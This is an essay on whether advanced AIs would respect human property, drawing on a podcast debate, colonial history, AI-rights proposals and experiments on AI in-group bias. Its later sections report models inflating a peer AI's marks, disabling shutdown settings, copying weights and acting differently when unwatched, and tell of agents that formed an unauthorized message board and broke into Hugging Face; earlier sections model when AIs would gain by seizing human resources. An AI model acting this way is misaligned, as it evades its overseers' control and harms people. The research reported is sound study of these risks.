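The newest three could go ahead without the other seven, and each would gain more that way, getting about 17 and risking only 1. They would then have to deal with the seven older AIs. On AXRP, Assadi suggested that frightened older AIs might stage something like a general strike or demand higher wages. If each of the newest AIs lost more than about 16 as a result, they would do better to leave humans alone.

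Filan saw a way round this, because an AI could run copies of itself on computers it had taken from weaker AIs, while a conquering army can't turn captured land into more copies of its soldiers. In the example, robbing the other seven as well would bring each of the newest AIs another 233. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so the older AIs could threaten to destroy theirs. He also thought that simple, repetitive work would always suit small AIs, so the victors would end up having to build more of them. Filan expected owners to protect valuable computers better. Neither had much evidence, and both treated the question as open.

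The argument also depends on the next targets acting in time, which the abbots did not. Assadi adapts Martin Niemöller's lines about the groups the Nazis came for one after another. But in those lines Niemöller, a German pastor who had at first supported Hitler, confessed that he had failed to speak out for the others. AIs may be better at seeing where a precedent leads, but Filan gave a reason to doubt it. He said that people who expect powerful AIs have some reason to set a good example by not killing pigs, yet most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answered that pigs don't keep to any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs would know that better AIs were coming.

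His other reply is that the two sides need not be "AIs" and "humans". Most differences between groups never lead to war, and an AI that had worked for years in a firm with human owners might care more about that firm than about AIs in general. If rival coalitions each included humans, a coalition that robbed all humans would be robbing its own allies. This would protect humans well while they still had something to offer a coalition. But Assadi acknowledges that once humans are more fully obsolete, the coalitions might consist entirely of AIs.

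Even if theft was a mistake for every AI, one of them might make it. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying, and that after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police one another the way he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

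### India, the Cherokee and Tasmania

Assadi also argues from history that conquerors rarely took everything, even when they shared no legal system with the people they conquered, and that those who did were often worse off for it. His three main cases are British India, the removal of the Cherokee, and Tasmania.

He is right that Britain did not confiscate all property in India. When British rule ended in 1947, Indian princes still governed about two-fifths of the country, and the ruler of Hyderabad, whom he mentions, lost his state to independent India the following year. But respect for property does not fully explain the princes' survival. In the 1840s and 1850s, the governor-general Lord Dalhousie annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 he took Awadh from an allied king, citing misgovernment. A great rebellion followed in 1857, and in 1858 Queen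 Victoria promised to respect the princes' treaties.

In March 1858 the British confiscated almost all the landed property in Awadh, then gave most of it back to landlords who submitted. Thomas Metcalf's *Land, Landlords, and the British Raj* (1979) explains that the British wanted these landlords as allies because the 1857 rebellion had shown how much influence they had over the peasants. Britain also needed the peasants, whose taxes paid for its army and officials. So the case mostly shows that a conqueror will leave property with people who can cause trouble or whose work it can tax.

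In his account of the Cherokee, Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Indians to take up modern farming and sell the land they no longer needed, with Andrew Jackson, who broke the government's promises and drove them out. He thinks Jefferson's policy was working and that Jackson's was both cruel and irrational, irrational because western tribes learned from it not to trust the United States.

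In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would obtain the Indian land in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then give up land to pay it. He also drafted a constitutional amendment to help move eastern tribes across the Mississippi, as Anthony Wallace recounts in *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999). The Cherokee took up farming, wrote a constitution in 1827, and refused to sell any more land. Georgia then extended its own laws over their country and barred Indians from testifying against white people in its courts, so a Cherokee farmer could see a white man steal his cattle and have no way to prove it.

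In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's suit against Georgia, ruling that the nation was not a foreign state. The next year it heard a case brought by Samuel Worcester, a white missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. Chief Justice Marshall held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Georgia ignored the ruling and distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and President Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty that the nation's government rejected, and the Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 the army rounded up most of the Cherokee and held them in camps. Soldiers escorted the first few parties west, but the nation's own leaders ran the journey for most of the people, who arrived by early 1839. Historians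 often estimate that about 4,000 Cherokee died.

The Seminole resisted removal from Florida for seven years, and about 1,500 American soldiers died there, which supports Assadi's point about bad faith. But his precedent argument also predicts that the robbers will start to doubt that their own property is safe, and there is little sign that white Americans did. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes northern investors putting money into cotton land that Indians had just been forced to leave. In 1810 the Supreme Court had protected white buyers of a huge tract that Georgia had sold corruptly, though Indians still occupied much of it. White Americans evidently trusted the law to protect their property from the state while it failed to protect the Cherokee.

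Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation made sense for the conquerors. He says that the island's isolated people had lost most of their technology, had no authorities to negotiate with, and are now basically extinct, apart from one small mixed population. The last two claims are wrong, at least as he puts them.

Tasmanian Aboriginal people had clans with territories and war leaders, though no king or parliament. Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014) estimates that they killed more than 200 colonists in the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent over 2,000 men across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but the men captured only two. Negotiation worked better. At the end of 1831 the government's agent George Augustus Robinson, travelling with Aboriginal envoys, reached the last fighters of two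 of the strongest nations, led by Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta. They came to Hobart and met the governor.

In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argues that the Aboriginal Tasmanians made an agreement with the British, who then failed to honour it. The British sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island in the Bass Strait, where most died, largely of lung diseases. In 1846 eight of the survivors told Queen Victoria in a petition that they had not been taken prisoner and had freely given up their country to the governor, George Arthur. Arthur later told London that it had been a fatal error not to make a treaty at the start.

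Families descended from Aboriginal Tasmanian women and sealers were living on the Bass Strait islands when a woman named Truganini died in 1876, though many Australians long believed that the Tasmanians had died out with her. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island, had eleven children and recorded songs in her own language around 1900. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Aboriginal people and others dispute some claims of descent, but a community plainly exists. In 1995 the state returned land at twelve places to the community.

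Tasmania's leaders did negotiate, but it did them little good because the British no longer needed their consent. Humans therefore have less reason to feel safe just because they can understand and make offers.

### Starting inside the system

Assadi's main answer to all such cases is that the conquered peoples met their conquerors as strangers, whereas AIs would share a legal origin with humans because they arise inside human law and property. He accepts that the gap in ability between AIs and humans may eventually be as wide as he thinks the gap was in Tasmania, but says that by then AIs would long have depended on the same courts and registers as humans.

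The Jews whom Germany denationalized also began inside the system, but that did little to protect their property. In April 1938 the government ordered Jews to register any wealth above 5,000 marks. In November, after mobs had attacked them across the country, it fined them collectively a billion marks. A decree of November 1941 took nationality and property from any Jew living abroad, including those Germany had deported across the border. Tax offices and banks carried out much of this, using the same records that secured everyone else's property. Frank Bajohr found that at least 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought Jewish households' belongings at auction, apparently trusting that what they bought would remain theirs.

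A legal system can also dispossess people without singling them out. Between about 1750 and 1850, the British Parliament passed some 4,000 acts to enclose common fields and pastures. Enclosure required the consent of the owners of most of the land in a parish, but not of most of its inhabitants. Large landowners carried it out, so it didn't make them fear for their own property. Villagers who could prove a legal right usually received a plot, often too small to live on, while many who had grazed a cow by custom got nothing.

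AIs might dispossess humans in a similar way without stealing anything. They could lobby for a tax on land at the rate its most productive user could afford, which would force most human owners to sell. Every AI would pay the same tax, so none would need to fear being dispossessed next. Fear of setting a precedent would therefore not protect humans from such a tax, although political rights might.

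Britain's landed families are a better example for Assadi. In the 1870s about 7,000 of them owned four-fifths of the country's land. Over the next fifty years they lost control of Parliament and most of their economic importance, but the new rulers did not confiscate their estates. Governments taxed them more heavily, and in Ireland the state lent tenants money to buy out their landlords on generous terms. Bankers and manufacturers owned property under the same law and had no wish to weaken it. They also sent their sons to school with the landowners' sons and married into landowning families, which AIs could not do.

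So a shared legal origin helps most when the rising group relies on a rule that also covers the declining group, and when no existing legal category separates the two. Germany created such a category when it defined who was a Jew. Human law already separates humans from AIs by treating humans as persons and AIs as property.

### Giving AIs something to lose

At present, AIs are outside the legal community that humans belong to. An AI can't own anything, sue anyone or hold a customer to a promise. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, whose work on war between humans and AIs came up earlier, think this makes conflict more likely. In *44* (2025), an earlier interview on the AXRP podcast, Salib said that how AIs treat humans will depend largely on how humans treat them, and that treating them as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

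*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and capable AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though both would lose heavily in a fight. Repeated dealings can keep the peace in such a dilemma, but they don't help if the first successful attack does permanent damage.

A made-up example shows how rights could change this. Suppose an AI that attacked would win with probability 0.7 and would then hold resources worth 100, and that it would get nothing if it lost. Attacking is worth 70 to it. If it stays peaceful as someone's property, its owner keeps what it earns and can alter or delete it at any time, so peace is worth perhaps 10. Now suppose it can work for pay and spend the money on whatever it wants, and that this is worth 8 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth

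8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80,

and the AI does better not to attack. Humans who profit from the trade also have less reason to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein propose three kinds of rights that the law already gives to companies. Contract rights let an AI make buyers keep their promises, property rights let it keep what they pay, and the right to bring tort claims lets it sue people who damage it or its property. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one many countries give to animals, would have little effect because it would give the AI nothing to gain by trading. They also regard the economic rights as a foundation for any duties the law might later place on AIs. For example, a court can't usefully order an AI to pay damages if it isn't allowed to have money.

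*Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to get better at hiding them and evading control. Humans would then have to keep outwitting increasingly capable AIs.

The precedent argument also depends on AIs owning something, because an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose if property becomes insecure. Assadi adds that denying AIs rights would encourage them to unite against humans. He mentions Haiti, where the former slave Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of most of the remaining French in 1804, shortly after defeating an army that Napoleon had sent to regain control.

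But fear of revolt doesn't always persuade owners to grant rights. Assadi told AXRP that in the Virginia legislature's debate after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, someone compared slavery to keeping tigers, which might profit the owner but endangered everyone nearby. The legislature rejected abolition and passed harsher laws against Black people instead. Companies that own AIs could likewise ask for stricter controls and keep the profits.

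Filan objected that training an advanced AI is very expensive and few companies would do it if the AI could keep its wages, so the proposal might amount to a hidden pause on AI development. Assadi answered that a company could train its AI to want to hand over its earnings, which would give the company a strong financial reason to work out how to control what AIs want. Assadi also suggested that the law could give the company a share of the AI's income. Filan replied to the first suggestion that anyone who could make an AI give away its money could make it do other things too, and would hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi thinks the first AIs will be easy to train this way, but that the values of later ones may gradually drift, and by then humans would want a working system of property to fall back on.

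That is a sensible plan if the drift comes late. If it comes early, humans will have given wealth and legal standing to AIs whose aims they misjudged. Those AIs would have more to lose from a war but would also be better able to win one.

### When human work is worth nothing

Trade between humans and AIs could continue for some time after AIs became better at every job. An AI with limited time can gain by paying a person for simple work while it does something more valuable. But the cost of running an AI limits what people can earn. If an AI does ten times as much work as a person and costs $1 an hour in chips and power, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents an hour.

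At that price humans could not live on their wages, and AIs would gain very little by hiring them. In the example above, if the value of peaceful trade to the AI fell from 8 a year to 1, peace would be worth 10 again and attacking would still be worth 70. Salib and Goldstein's case is therefore strongest while AIs want to buy human labour. Assadi says this reliance on human labour is the main difference between their proposal and his, since he expects humans to live entirely on what they own.

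His historical cases, however, mostly involve conquerors who wanted the labour of the people they conquered. In the interview, he says the Mongols considered killing the people of northern China and using the land as pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser from a people who had earlier ruled the region, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead, promising large yearly payments of silver, silk and grain. He could not have made this argument if the Chinese had produced nothing the Mongols wanted. AIs would have no reason to trade with humans whose work was worthless, but they would still have a reason to seize the land and energy those humans owned.

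The precedent argument would then have to succeed without support from trade. The best evidence for it is that people who have stopped working usually keep their savings. Younger people could take those savings, but they expect to grow old themselves. AIs that expected newer models to replace them might respect humans' property for the same reason, but AIs whose owners or designers could keep upgrading them might not. Assadi answers that humans might then be upgraded too, which he thinks would help, although he says his proposal does not rely on it.

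### If AIs rise suddenly

Assadi expects AIs to gain power gradually because their abilities develop unevenly. They can be far better than people at some tasks and still need people for others. This would give many kinds of AIs time to acquire property and find places in human organizations. In the arithmetic above, a gradual rise gives each AI more to lose and leaves older and weaker AIs whose property might be taken next.

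A sudden rise removes both protections. A single AI that could defeat everyone would take the whole 50, because it would have nobody to fear. Assadi says such an AI would have no practical reason not to steal everything. Ten AIs that rose together within weeks would be little safer for humans, because they would not yet own much. If each owned only 2 instead of 100, it would come out ahead by taking 5 from humans, even if it was certain to lose the 2. Fear of a precedent can't deter an AI with so little to lose, although fear of the other nine might.

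The chance of a sudden rise depends partly on what happens when AIs do the research that improves AI. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that *r* has been above 1 in AI. But during an explosion in AI progress there would be no time to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to produce their own training data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent in his post, which he last revised in January 2026.

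Davidson's estimates of *r* are very noisy, as Assadi admits, and his own figure is a personal judgement. He also told Filan that if AIs had property rights, the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction or enslavement would be roughly 5 to 10 per cent, and perhaps twice that without them. Much of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or a well-coordinated group of AIs, quickly outgrowing the rest of the economy. He does not think property rights can solve that problem, and prefers a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to make companies pay punitive damages if they come close to causing it.

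## How present AI systems treat humans and other AIs

The precedent argument fails if AIs come to trust one another to rob only humans. No AI today owns anything that another AI could steal, so nobody can watch that trust develop. But researchers can put language models, the systems behind chatbots, into small artificial situations and check whether they treat an AI differently from a person. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026. They test behavior far removed from seizing property, such as how a model divides points or whether it gives in to a wrong answer.

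### Sharing points with agents and with humans

In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel described dividing English schoolboys into groups for trivial reasons, such as which of two painters they preferred, and asking them to award small sums of money to other boys they couldn't identify. The boys favoured their own group, although they gained nothing personally.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 64 agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions and keep a memory of past ones. They sorted the agents into two groups. In each trial, one agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of thirteen columns in a table. Each column showed how many points each recipient would get. Columns further left gave more to the first recipient and less to the second, so an agent without favourites would choose a column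 near the middle.

The three kinds of table differed in how much one recipient lost for each point the other gained. If the other group loses two points for each point an agent's own group gains, an agent that favours its own group harms the other group more than it helps its own. To separate favouritism from a general preference for equal shares, Wang and colleagues compared how agents divided points between members of different groups with how they divided them between two members of the same group.

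When both groups were made up of agents, the agents favoured their own group with all three kinds of table. When the experimenters told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and their choices moved back towards the middle. Wang and colleagues also report that the bias can return when agents doubt that the others are human. The researchers think models learn favouritism from human writing, and separately learn a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when a model believes it is dealing with a person.

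That explanation is plausible, but the result may mean less than it appears to. Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys are widely taught in psychology courses, so a model may recognize the set-up and produce the textbook answer. It may also have learned that an AI that shortchanges humans makes a bad impression. And the points were worthless, so the agents gave up nothing by being fair.

Still, this is better treatment than the refugees in Arendt's account received. Being human did nothing for them, whereas it was enough to stop these agents' bias, but only if the agents believed it. Officials in Myanmar could deny that a Rohingya farmer was a citizen once they had taken away his identity card, and a person who deals with an AI only through text has no such proof of being human. As AIs get better at imitating people, other AIs will have good reason to doubt anyone who claims to be human.

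### Giving in to a wrong majority

Arendt thought the worst loss for stateless people was that nobody had to take notice of their opinions. Psychologists have a standard way to measure how much notice someone takes of others, which Solomon Asch used in the 1950s. He asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer, and about 32 per cent of the replies matched the group's. In a later experiment by Dominic Abrams and others, people conformed 58 per cent of the time when the group was their own and 8 per cent when it was a rival one.

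Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted this test for twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The nine tasks ranged from a written version of Asch's line-comparison task to science questions and logic puzzles. In each trial, a model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. When the models knew nothing about the participants, they dropped the answer they had given alone and adopted the group's 13.3 per cent of the time.

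The experimenters then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the participants. The groups were AIs and humans in one version, the model's own family and OpenAI's GPT models in another, and just "blue" and "green" in a third. The table shows how often the models gave in.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (no significant change) |
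| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% (no significant change) | 6.9% |
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models therefore went along with a majority of AIs in about one extra trial out of 24. This effect is small compared with the one in people, who conformed 26 percentage points more often when the group was their own. The models gave in to a human majority about as often as to participants with no label, although they readily discounted any other rival group, even one that differed from them only by a colour.

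Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train models to defer to people, and this training may cancel the usual suspicion of outsiders. Or the models may already have assumed that unlabelled participants in a study were human, in which case the label added no information. If the second explanation is right, the 11.8 per cent figure isn't evidence that the models have any special respect for humans.

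The researchers also added a participant who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, a single such ally cut conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Across the three kinds of group, however, the models followed their own side's wrong majority more often when someone from the other side correctly contradicted it (21.4 per cent of the time) than when it was unanimous (16.7 per cent). The increase was smallest when the dissenter was human, but people who try to correct a group of AIs from outside could still make its members more likely to follow the wrong majority.

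These models had to answer at once. When asked to reason step by step, they gave in to unlabelled participants only 6.7 per cent of the time, and most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from chance. A slight difference between the blue and green labels remained. The most capable systems now usually reason before they answer, so the bias probably matters less for them, although these tests did not include the leading commercial models.

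Trusting an AI's opinion more than a person's is different from denying that the person has rights. A judge may believe a surveyor over a farmer about where a boundary runs and still protect the farmer's land up to that boundary. But if a court always believed one kind of witness, other people could lose a good deal of land without any change in the law.

### A taste for model-written text

Buyers and employers already use language models to sort through offers, so a preference for AI writing could cost people money fairly soon. Laurito, Davis and colleagues' 2024 preprint *AI AI Bias* tested for such a preference with descriptions of products and scientific papers. The published version, *AI–AI bias* (2025), added films and used newer models.

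Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by humans. Five language models wrote their own versions for the same items. Each model then read a human version and a model-written version and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The instructions did not mention who had written either text. Thirteen research assistants also made some of the choices, without knowing who had written the texts, because the models might write better than the humans. The researchers counted a model's preference as bias only where it was stronger than the research assistants' preference.

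When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the gap between the models and the human assistants was widest for products. The models chose the item with the GPT-4 description 89 per cent of the time, and the assistants 36 per cent. For papers the figures were 78 and 61 per cent, and for films 70 and 58 per cent. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gaps for products and papers were smaller, and there was no gap for films.

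Some of the models tended to pick whichever text came first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, but a habit like this can still hide a strong preference. Suppose a model takes the first text 80 per cent of the time without regard to its content, and in the remaining cases chooses the model-written one nine times out of ten. Its overall rate will be

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.58,

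which looks like a mild preference.

The researchers worried that people might have to pay for an AI to write their applications and advertisements just to get a fair hearing, a cost they called a "gate tax". More speculatively, if AI agents did much of the buying and selling, they might gradually stop dealing with humans, even without agreeing to do so or having anything against them.

Zekai Yu, a computer scientist, questioned whether the experiment had found prejudice. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025), Yu pointed out that the models were not told who wrote each text, so they may only have been responding to style. The human texts may also have been less polished. In *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and their co-authors answered that professionals often write product descriptions, that scientists work hard on their abstracts,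 and that the comparison with human judges was meant to account for differences in quality. They accepted that the models might be reacting to style. But a model that treats writing style as evidence about a product is making a mistake, and the seller whose product it rejects still loses the sale.

Yu is probably right about the mechanism, and the reply is right about the effect. The weakest part of the experiment is the comparison with humans, because only six human assistants judged each kind of text. Kulveit and colleagues agreed that future studies should use a larger and more diverse group of judges.

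A preference for AI writing in general could also hide a narrower preference, in which each model favours its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this by rebuilding the results from the 21,828 valid choices in the original data. Let *s* be the share of trials in which a given model chose the text of a given writer, which could be another model or itself, over the human version. The reanalysis splits it into

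*s* = *m* + *a* + *b* + *g*,

where *m* is the average, *a* is how much all the models liked that writer's text, *b* is how much that chooser liked model-written text in general, and *g* is an extra amount that applies only when a model judges its own writing.

For products, models chose their own text 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' text 77.5 per cent, so *g* was 0.013. Over all three kinds of item it was 0.019. Żatuchin tested whether that could be chance by shuffling the choosers' model labels in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The models therefore showed no detectable favouritism towards themselves. The test would almost certainly have detected a premium of 0.05, but it could have missed one of 0.02 or 0.03. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and says readers should bear this in mind, but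 anyone can repeat the calculation from public data. No model in the data is newer than 2024.

The original finding still holds, since all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 per cent of the time. For humans, this shared preference for AI writing may be worse than if each AI preferred only its own. In that case AIs would discount one another as much as they discounted people, but a shared preference puts only humans at a disadvantage. Still, anyone can get past this barrier by asking a chatbot to rewrite a letter, which is much easier than rewriting a criminal code, as Japan had to do.

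When experimenters tell a model who it is, it can strongly favour itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told some models their true identity and convinced others that they were a different model. The models favoured whichever identity they had been given, including when they assessed job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots. Because instructions determine which identity such a model favours, somebody could write instructions that make models side with people or against them.

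### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

In the experiments so far, no AI broke a rule for another AI's sake. Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models a chance to do so in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They placed each model in a fictional company and gave it a routine job that would harm a second AI. In one scenario, the model had to mark twenty of the second AI's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail, and a failing mark meant the second AI would be shut down. In another, the model had to clear files from a server that held the second AI's weights, the numerical values that AI needed to run.

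The model also came across a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, 2026).

All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its marks, changing a setting to disable the shutdown, or copying its weights to another server. Some followed instructions when they believed people were monitoring them and cheated when they believed nobody was. The rates varied widely and reached 99 per cent in some conditions. They were highest for AIs with a good record of cooperation, but the models sometimes protected uncooperative ones too. Berkeley RDI, Song's research centre, stressed in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that "peer-preservation" is only a label for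 this behaviour and does not imply that models are conscious or truly intend anything.

This behavior could reflect loyalty among AIs or a reluctance to ruin any colleague, and the design can't distinguish between the two. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, tried to separate them by keeping the same history of cooperation but replacing the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low mark. The four models tested showed no significant difference in how often they cheated for the human and for the AI.

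This result is the most reassuring in the group, at least for anyone worried about a line between AIs and humans, but it is modest. The replication used only one of the original ways of telling the model about its colleague, and it confirmed the direction of the original findings more firmly than their size. Some of Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Asking models to reason harder made Gemini 3 Flash copy weights more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. The harms also weren't equal, since a person who loses a job can find another. No model in the replication had to choose between an AI and a person, but Potter's group has since built scenarios that force that choice.

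The models' written reasoning makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as confusion. According to the replication, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it was going against its instructions, and gave a reason, in 99 per cent of the cases where it misbehaved. Some Claude models openly refused the task on the grounds that shutting down the other AI would be unethical.

An AI that bends the rules for a colleague resembles Andrew Cohen's dog owner, who bargained on his pet's behalf, and humans might welcome such a sponsor. But the models cheated most for colleagues who had been useful to them, so people could expect to lose this protection as their work lost its value. The cheating also worked against the humans who had set the task, so an AI that protected a human employee this way would be acting against the employer's interests.

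### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability formed a group that OpenAI had not planned and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

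Soffer and colleagues, citing the investigations, write that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". The agents developed norms and came under strong pressure to conform to them, even to the point of "bravely dying for the collective". According to the replication, agents also took unauthorized actions to help their peers.

This sounds a little like a society in Bull's sense. Its rules also seem to have applied only within the group, since they did not keep some 700 agents from attacking a company that had nothing to do with the test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. If so, they had no quarrel with Hugging Face and attacked it because it had something that looked useful. Most of the outsiders in this history met the powers that dispossessed them in the same way.

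But calling the agents a society of AI powers would be a mistake. They all belonged to one company and took part in the same test, and Yudkowsky and Soares would count programs that work to the same end as a single AI. Language models also write to suit their situation, so the agents' talk of dying for the collective may come partly from science fiction. The break-in was real whatever the agents called themselves, and so was OpenAI's control over them. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

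None of the systems in these experiments is an independent power. Each runs on computers people can switch off, owns nothing, and can't hold another AI to a promise. This weakens the reassuring results as much as the alarming ones. Wang's agents treated humans fairly, but companies had trained the underlying models to behave well towards people and can retrain a model that behaves badly. Similarly, someone who watched Britain buy land from Māori in 1841 would have learned little about what Britain would do twenty years later.

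A more direct test of the precedent argument would give agents resources they could lose and let them take from humans or from one another over many rounds. Experimenters could then see whether agents that had watched humans being robbed began to guard their own property. The results would give a first rough estimate of *q*, the chance that a rule protecting only AIs breaks down.
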